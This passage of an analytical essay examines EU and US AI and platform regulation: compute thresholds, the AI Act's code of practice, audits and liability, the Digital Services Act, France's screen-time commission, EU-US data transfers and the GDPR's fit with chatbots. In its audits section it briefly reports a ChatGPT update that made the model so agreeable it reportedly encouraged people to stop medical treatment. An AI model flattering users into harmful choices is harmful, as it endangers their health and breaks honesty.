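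Lawmakers adopted computing power as a measure of capability because they had no better one. It works only while models that use more computing are reliably more capable than those that use less. Better algorithms weaken that link because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Carey adds that developers may shift computing from training a model to running it, which can lower the training total while making the model more capable.

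A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore miss some of the models it is meant to cover. Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but it must publish a report before releasing a new model only if that model is also above the threshold. This gap supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047, but the law he signed has it too. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the number of operations, but not the $100 million condition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented that condition as a reassurance because only new legislation could change it. As training got cheaper, however, models that cost less than $100 million to train could have escaped the law even if they exceeded the operations threshold.

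The European threshold is less likely to miss capable models, because a model can be well under 10^26 and still far above 10^25, and the Commission can designate one that falls below both. But because the threshold is low, it will cover more and more unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it. New York's legislature tried a different approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that the state's RAISE Act at that stage also covered smaller models that a developer had derived from large ones by "distillation", which means training a small model to imitate a big one. This helps to cover models that become capable with less computing through distillation, but not those that do so through better algorithms.

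### What counts as a systemic risk

Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, sees a more basic problem than the number. He argues that the Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing it. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so the standard changes whenever those models improve. A developer who knows that a model has passed the 10^25 threshold still doesn't know which dangers to look for.

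He compares this with EU rules on fishing nets, which set the size of the mesh so that small fish could escape. The rules wrote into law the assumption that small fish should be spared. Scientists later questioned it, because catching the big fish removes those most likely to breed more big fish.

Carey also objects that the Act leaves the details to the code of practice, which developers help to write before assessing their own models. He expects developers to prefer risks that engineers can measure. As evidence, he cites a draft of the code that moved risks to fundamental rights from the list developers must consider to a list they may consider.

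Carey treats two kinds of uncertainty as one. Whether a model is above 10^25 is one of the clearer questions in the Act, and a developer can usually answer it before training starts. Carey is right that the developer's resulting duties were very unclear when the Act passed. The final code, published in July 2025, clarified much of this by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This list makes the duties more predictable by narrowing them, roughly as he feared.

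*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* views the same rules more favourably, as a shift from reacting to harm to anticipating it. The two assessments can largely be reconciled, because a law that tries to anticipate unfamiliar harm has to leave some terms open. Carey's remaining complaint is that the Act puts heavy duties on models and light ones on the general-purpose products built from them. The need for open terms does not excuse this imbalance, which matters because people encounter the product, and its design can make a model much safer or much more dangerous.

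### G'sell on applying the Act

The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission can fine model developers from August 2026. Under the original timetable, according to ActuIA, most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027.

In November 2025, the month G'sell gave a talk on the Act's implementation, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems. They would start once technical standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. The EU's 2026 amendment grew out of this proposal. Industry and the American government had been pressing for delay since at least June 2025, according to a discussion on Tech Policy Press.

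G'sell criticised the postponement in an interview, Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026). She said that Europe adopts ambitious rules and then backs down for fear of President Trump's reaction, which sends "a very contradictory signal". The English version is dated 3 June 2026, but she describes Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as newly issued. She therefore probably gave the interview that December or soon after, when the postponement was still a proposal.

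The late technical standards were a better reason for delay than fear of Trump, because companies were supposed to rely on them to show that they complied. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, found that businesses struggled with uncertainty, overlapping rules and a lack of guidance. Enforcing the duties on time would have held companies to requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. But G'sell's point about the signal still holds, since a delay proposed nine months before the deadline mostly rewards the companies that hadn't prepared. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place, so it was less of a retreat on the models that had worried her most in her generative AI report.

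Her argument for a single law is stronger, and Gerard de Graaf had also defended one at the Stanford panel. In Silicon Valley, she usually argues that the EU acted to avoid having 27 national laws. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act, gave the same reason in an interview with the business school IESE. *Patchwork vs Framework* (Bowen and Lölfing, 2026) likewise contrasts one European framework with a fragmented American system. But the Act has not entirely stopped national legislation, since Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025. The Act also does little about overlap with other EU laws, one of the difficulties Hacker and colleagues found companies facing.

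G'sell no longer expects the AI Act to have a Brussels effect like the GDPR's. She blames Trump's hostility to European rules and the doubts within Europe that followed the 2024 competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Her impressions from a trip to Asia suggest another reason, which is that regulators in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have little use for elaborate rules on model developers. They assume that other countries will build the large models and that their own companies will build applications on top.

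This seems right about governments but is less clear for companies, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the European code of practice, and a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested the model it sells everywhere else. It is hard to say how much of that testing is due to the Act, since Carey notes that many developers already met many of its requirements.

### Audits, liability and insurance

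G'sell's proposals would work even where no such law exists. She wants independent audits before a product reaches the market, citing an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that, by her account, it encouraged people to stop medical treatment. She concludes that developers can't be the only ones to check their systems.

Under the European rules, providers of most high-risk systems may assess themselves, while the code of practice asks for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law requiring AI labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). But auditing a company's practices is different from auditing each product before release, which the ChatGPT case shows is hard. Developers change their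 models often, so a law would have to say which updates need a new audit, and auditors would have had to think of testing ChatGPT for flattery.

G'sell's second proposal is liability. She tells Americans that if they don't want ex ante rules (duties that apply before release), they should expect to answer for the harm in court. She cites seven complaints filed together against OpenAI in California over young people who took their own lives after using ChatGPT. A court would find it difficult to call a chatbot's answer "defective", because the answer depends on what the user typed, so G'sell would have the court examine how the company developed, tested and released the model. This is sensible, but it makes liability depend on the documents and tests that ex ante rules produce. Without those rules, a family would have to reconstruct the company's decisions from whatever it chose to write down.

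She considers insurance the decisive part. If an insurer refuses to cover a model that no independent auditor has tested, the company has to get the audit whether or not the law requires it. This research was at an early stage, and she acknowledged that some insurers consider false AI outputs entirely uninsurable because they can't predict a model's behaviour from the data.

A bigger obstacle, she added, is that the largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance. The pressure would therefore fall on small companies that build products on other people's models and can't give auditors access to those models. These companies might pass the pressure on by choosing only suppliers who accept audits, but a small customer has little leverage over OpenAI or Google. For the models covered by the systemic-risk rules, insurance looks like a weak substitute for a legal duty to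 test.

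## Platforms and personal data: the Digital Services Act, transatlantic transfers and the GDPR

The EU used the term "systemic risk" in its rules for online platforms two years before applying it to AI models. In the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, the term means harm to society at large from the biggest platforms and search engines, for instance to elections or children's health. The DSA's duties are cumulative, so each kind of service in this table also has the duties in the rows above it.

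| Service | Example | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary | Internet access provider | Name a contact point, explain its content rules, report yearly on moderation |
| Hosting service | Web host | Let anyone report illegal content, give users reasons for removing or hiding their posts |
| Online platform | Social network, marketplace | Handle complaints, label adverts, avoid manipulative design |
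| Very large platform or search engine | Service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo a yearly audit, give researchers data |

Small companies, with fewer than 50 employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt from most of the platform duties. G'sell thought the cut-off was too low, because a company that grows just past it takes on heavy costs. She mistakenly gave the cut-off as 250 employees and €50 million, which are the limits for medium-sized companies. The actual cut-off is lower, which strengthens her objection.

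Hosting companies are still not liable for illegal content they don't know about, provided they remove it quickly once they learn of it. National law determines what is illegal, and no government may order a platform to monitor everything its users post. The DSA's list of very large services includes TikTok, AliExpress, Zalando and Booking.com, and nearly half of the companies on it are not American. EU Law Analysis (2025) cites this list to rebut the claim that the EU passed the DSA to punish American companies.

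Every year, a very large platform must study how its recommendation, moderation and advertising systems could spread illegal content or damage fundamental rights, public debate, public health or the well-being of minors. It must also do this before launching a feature that could seriously affect those risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing an algorithm, its content rules or the layout of a page. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover.

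### G'sell's assessment of the DSA

In November 2021, while the EU was still negotiating the DSA, the chair published a paper by G'sell on the regulation and self-regulation of social networks. She later assessed the finished law in full in a chapter of *Content Regulation in the European Union* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2023), a collection from a digital law institute in Trier, Germany.

G'sell approved of the DSA's main technique of regulating how platforms make decisions more than what they decide. A platform that removes a post, hides it or cuts off its advertising income must tell the user why, and the user can appeal. She compared this to a court case, since each decision has to follow a rule known in advance, come with reasons and be open to challenge. Some scholars object that mainly educated and experienced users will exercise these rights. She answered that procedure may still be the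 most pragmatic limit on the arbitrary power of platforms.

G'sell had doubts about applying the Digital Services Act's procedures at the scale of the largest platforms, which process billions of posts a day. Qualified staff must supervise appeals, but a platform could comply by having someone approve a computer's answer in seconds. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform. G'sell feared that companies would pay for these procedures by spending less on the quality of their moderation.

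G'sell also asked what counts as an error. If Facebook's software removes a picture of Courbet's painting *The Origin of the World*, it has correctly detected nudity but wrongly removed a work of art that the rules allow. The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of their error rates but does not define an error. G'sell wanted regular tests for wrongful removals and missed violations, broken down by type of content and group of users. The breakdown would be an improvement because a low average error rate can hide a high one for a minority.

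She was more worried about systemic risk. Because almost anything can affect fundamental rights or public debate, she expected a "grey" category of legal posts that platforms would remove to be safe. She was also disappointed that the law didn't say which remedies should come first, and found little in the regulators' guidelines and reports that was binding.

*Digital Authoritarianism*, G'sell's chapter for the Oxford handbook, looks at private power more broadly. It identifies control of information, mass surveillance and an isolated national internet as the pillars of digital rule in China and Russia, and argues that democratic governments and dominant technology companies can use authoritarian methods too. It adds that technology may itself encourage such control, because code is all-powerful in cyberspace. Software can make an act impossible, so no one has the chance to break the rule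 and defend that decision in court.

That is a good argument for giving users reasons and appeals, but "authoritarianism" is a strong word for what a company does. A platform can silence a user and watch what she reads, but it cannot imprison her, and she can usually leave. The comparison works best for users who would lose a lot by leaving, such as a journalist whose readers are all on one network.

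### Musk's Twitter and the first fine

Two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, G'sell (2023) asked which parts of the DSA he would accept. Her article, *A French Perspective on Elon Musk's Twitter*, appeared on Lawfare, an American website on law and security. She reasoned that if Musk was consistent about free speech, he should not object to explaining moderation decisions, publishing information about algorithms and giving researchers data. She expected him to resist the duties on systemic risk, which extend to legal content, and the Commission's power to give platforms instructions in a crisis. She added that the DSA offered "little means to compel recalcitrant platforms".

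In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. *When a Blue Checkmark Becomes a €120 Million Problem*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes the case as the first major attempt to apply the DSA's rules for very large platforms. The Commission objected to the design of the blue checkmark, deficiencies in X's advertising-transparency tools and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The fine therefore concerned transparency, the part of the law that G'sell had thought Musk could most easily accept. Her forecast assumed he would be consistent, though she had warned in the same article that he was unpredictable.

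The fine also shows that the Commission can punish an uncooperative platform, though it came two years after the case opened. G'sell's worry about weak powers still has some force for systemic risk. It is fairly easy to show that an advertising archive doesn't work, but much harder to prove that a platform has done too little about a vague social harm.

The Commission tried a harder case in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It considered the app's screen-time and parental controls too easy to bypass. Szczepanski (2026), in *DG JUST vs. DG CONNECT*, saw this as one Commission department claiming the power to intervene in how services are designed while another was preparing its own law on the same subject. This kind of enforcement partly addresses G'sell's concern about free speech, because a platform can change how its app holds users'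 attention without removing legal posts. But addictive design is only one type of systemic risk. A July 2026 post from the DSA Observatory argued that the rules were particularly well suited to addressing the structural causes of online violence against women, but that enforcement had not yet achieved this.

Researchers' access to data has also improved. G'sell had warned that platforms could refuse requests by citing trade secrets, a term broad enough to cover algorithms and training data. Regulators can override that objection, but the DSA did not clearly give researchers the same right. She hoped the Commission would settle the matter in more detailed rules. According to Wikipedia's *Digital Services Act*, those rules took effect on 29 October 2025. They help with procedure, but regulators still have to weigh confidentiality against research.

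### The commission on children and screens

Addictive design was already a central concern of the expert group on children and screens that President Emmanuel Macron set up in January 2024. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced G'sell's appointment to the group in *Florence G'sell of the Cyber Policy Center appointed to expert group*. The neurologist Servane Mouton and the psychiatrist Amine Benyamina led the ten-member group, which met nearly 150 young people and heard more than a hundred experts and professionals in three months.

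The group's report, *Enfants et écrans* (Commission écrans, 2024), found a clear scientific consensus that screens contribute to lack of sleep, inactivity, obesity and poor eyesight. However, it found that research on brain development needed more work and that science did not yet recognise "screen addiction" as such. Social networks seemed to add to the risk of depression or anxiety in children who were already vulnerable.

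Its 29 proposals included a ladder of ages:

- no screens before 3, and little or no use before 6
- no mobile phone before 11
- from 11, a phone without internet access
- from 13, internet access but no social networks
- from 15, only social networks with an "ethical" design

The group also wanted to ban harmful design and give users a right to choose their own settings. It proposed reversing the burden of proof so that companies would have to show that their algorithms are safe. These measures put the responsibility on the companies that control the design, and they fit the evidence better than exact age limits do. The research does not show that safety begins at 13 rather than 12, and the commission described the ages as reference points to be reviewed regularly. The commission's last step would also require someone to decide which networks are ethical.

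France could not impose all this on platforms on its own, because the DSA bars member states from adding their own requirements on matters it covers. G'sell had made the same point about a German hate speech law. In July 2023, France had already passed a law requiring parental consent for children under 15 to have social network accounts, but had not brought it into force because it conflicted with EU law.

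When the group reported on 30 April 2024, there was no timetable for legislation, according to The Star's *France must curb child, teen use of smartphones, social media, says panel* (2024). Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale that June. In *Effets des écrans et des réseaux sociaux sur les mineurs*, the deputy Vojetta later blamed the dissolution for preventing the government from applying the group's recommendations. Morin-Desailly's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture* (2025) reported on a Senate bill on screens and social networks that December. In January 2026 the Assemblée nationale voted to ban social networks for children under 15, a simpler measure than the group's graduated recommendations that leaves out most of its thinking about design.

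### Sending personal data to the United States

The chair held its annual conference at the Assemblée nationale on 13 December 2023. The subject was the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which allows companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the keynote. Three months earlier, Philippe Latombe, a member of the Assemblée, had asked the EU's courts to annul the framework.

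EU law lets personal data flow freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's Court of Justice takes this to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Because the United States has no general federal privacy law, the two sides agreed in 2000 on Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles.

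Safe Harbour failed because American companies' privacy promises did not bind their government. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies obtained from technology companies, and Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2015 because American security demands took priority over its privacy principles, the authorities could gain general access to people's communications, and Europeans had no legal remedy.

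Privacy Shield, which replaced it in 2016, added assurances about surveillance and a State Department ombudsperson to receive complaints. The court struck it down as well in 2020. American law still did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

The third agreement was meant to answer both objections. In October 2022 President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind them. The Commission approved the new framework on 10 July 2023. In *Protection des données personnelles en Union européenne*, a question to the government, the French deputy Le Gall treated the framework as the third version of an agreement that the EU Court of Justice had already rejected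 twice.

Propp (2023) reported in *In the Shadow of the European Court of Justice* that Latombe had failed to get the framework suspended while his case went ahead. Latombe lost the case in September 2025, when the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, found the new review court sufficiently independent. But the judges assessed the situation as it was in July 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. Their removal left the board, one of the bodies meant to oversee the system, without a quorum.

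Latombe appealed to the court that struck down both earlier agreements. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) also discussed the framework's uncertain future with Schrems at a privacy conference in Washington. The framework's weakest point is that much of its protection depends on a presidential order, as Biden's AI policy did.

The alternative is to keep Europeans' data in Europe, but Chander argued in a 2020 article that this neither stops foreign surveillance nor improves privacy. His argument is strong for American cloud companies, since American law can require them to hand over data from a server in Frankfurt. A European supplier with no American business would be harder to compel, which is one of the better arguments for the industrial side of digital sovereignty that G'sell defended in 2022.

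### A wrong birth date and the GDPR

The GDPR restricts the processing of personal data within Europe as well as its transfer abroad. In September 2025 G'sell, writing as a visiting professor at Stanford, argued again that the GDPR is poorly suited to generative AI. *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (G'sell, 2025) discusses a complaint against OpenAI from a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong.

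Before asking about the mistake, she could ask whether the developer was allowed to train on her data at all. If the developer copied a web page about her, it needs a legal basis. It can't realistically obtain consent from millions of strangers, and consent under the GDPR must be for a specific purpose, which a general-purpose model hardly has. The remaining basis is "legitimate interest", which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted in December 2024 on three conditions. The developer must have a legitimate aim, such as building a helpful chatbot, it must be unable to reach that aim with less personal data or none, and the woman's rights must not outweigh its interest.

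The result may depend on where her birth date came from. She has less reason to object if she published it on her professional website than if somebody else posted it on a forum. A developer that copies a large part of the web will rarely know who published it, so the test is hard to apply to individuals.

Next, she can use her GDPR right to have incorrect data about her corrected, but the web page may have had the correct date all along. The model generates likely words rather than looking her up in a register, so there may be no wrong entry to correct. In the real complaint, OpenAI argued that it could only block all personal data about the man, and that this would restrict free expression and access to information because he was a public figure. In a far worse case in Norway, ChatGPT allegedly generated a claim that a man had murdered two of his children.

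A task force of the European Data Protection Board suggested in May 2024 that a model's training data and its answers needed different treatment. It said the purpose of training was not necessarily to produce accurate facts, but providers had to warn users that answers might be false. G'sell concluded that full compliance "appears unattainable".

She is probably right about guaranteeing that a chatbot never makes mistakes, but the general duty of accuracy requires only "every reasonable step". Blocking answers about the birth date of a woman with no public role would solve most of her problem and deprive the public of almost nothing. The separate right to correction does not have this limit, and the difficulty there is more serious.

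Finally, she may ask the company to erase her data. The company can delete the web page from its training set, but authorities disagree about whether the finished model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model does not, because the fragments of words and numbers inside it do not meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people. On this view, she could object to what the chatbot produces but could not demand changes to the model.

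The European Data Protection Board disagreed that December, holding that a model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk is negligible both that someone could deliberately extract the data and that an ordinary question would produce it. If this rule covers the woman's data, the company might have to retrain the model or make it "unlearn" her data. G'sell had described the practical obstacles in 2024, and she is also unsure whether either method would satisfy the law.

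The Board's view is more convincing. An encrypted file also consists of numbers that look nothing like a birth date, but people still regard it as containing one if somebody can extract it, and researchers have extracted training data from ChatGPT. However, the Board's test requires a separate assessment of each model, and nobody has said exactly what "negligible" means. The woman's case is awkward even under this test, because the model may have generated a wrong date itself, leaving no original record to erase.

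### Do broad laws age too fast?

G'sell concludes from such problems that broad laws become outdated too quickly, and she suggests more concrete and adaptable standards. She also points to Italy, which temporarily restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and later blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, while other member states did not do the same.

The evidence only partly supports this. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's vaguest concepts, and regulators could apply it to AI only because it is vague. The more specific rights to correction and erasure cause more trouble because they depend on a company keeping records it can find and change. Concrete rules can become outdated even faster, and the EU had to amend the much more detailed AI Act within about two years. Italy's separate course has more to do with who enforces the GDPR than with how old it is. The EU gave the Commission direct power over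 the largest platforms under the DSA partly because of complaints about how Ireland enforced the GDPR. It could centralise supervision of AI training in the same way without changing what the GDPR requires.

G'sell also thought substantive reform of the GDPR was unlikely soon. The Commission proposed such reform on 19 November 2025, two months after her article appeared, in the same package as the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person.

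In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. G'sell was wrong about how soon reform would reach the agenda, but the proposal still needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

Even if the Commission's proposal passed in full, it would do little about the wrong birth date. The right to object could help the woman if she used it before the developer trained the model. A developer would have to stop the model from revealing data about matters such as health or religion if removing the data took disproportionate effort, but this duty would not cover a birth date. The proposal also leaves the rules on accuracy unchanged.
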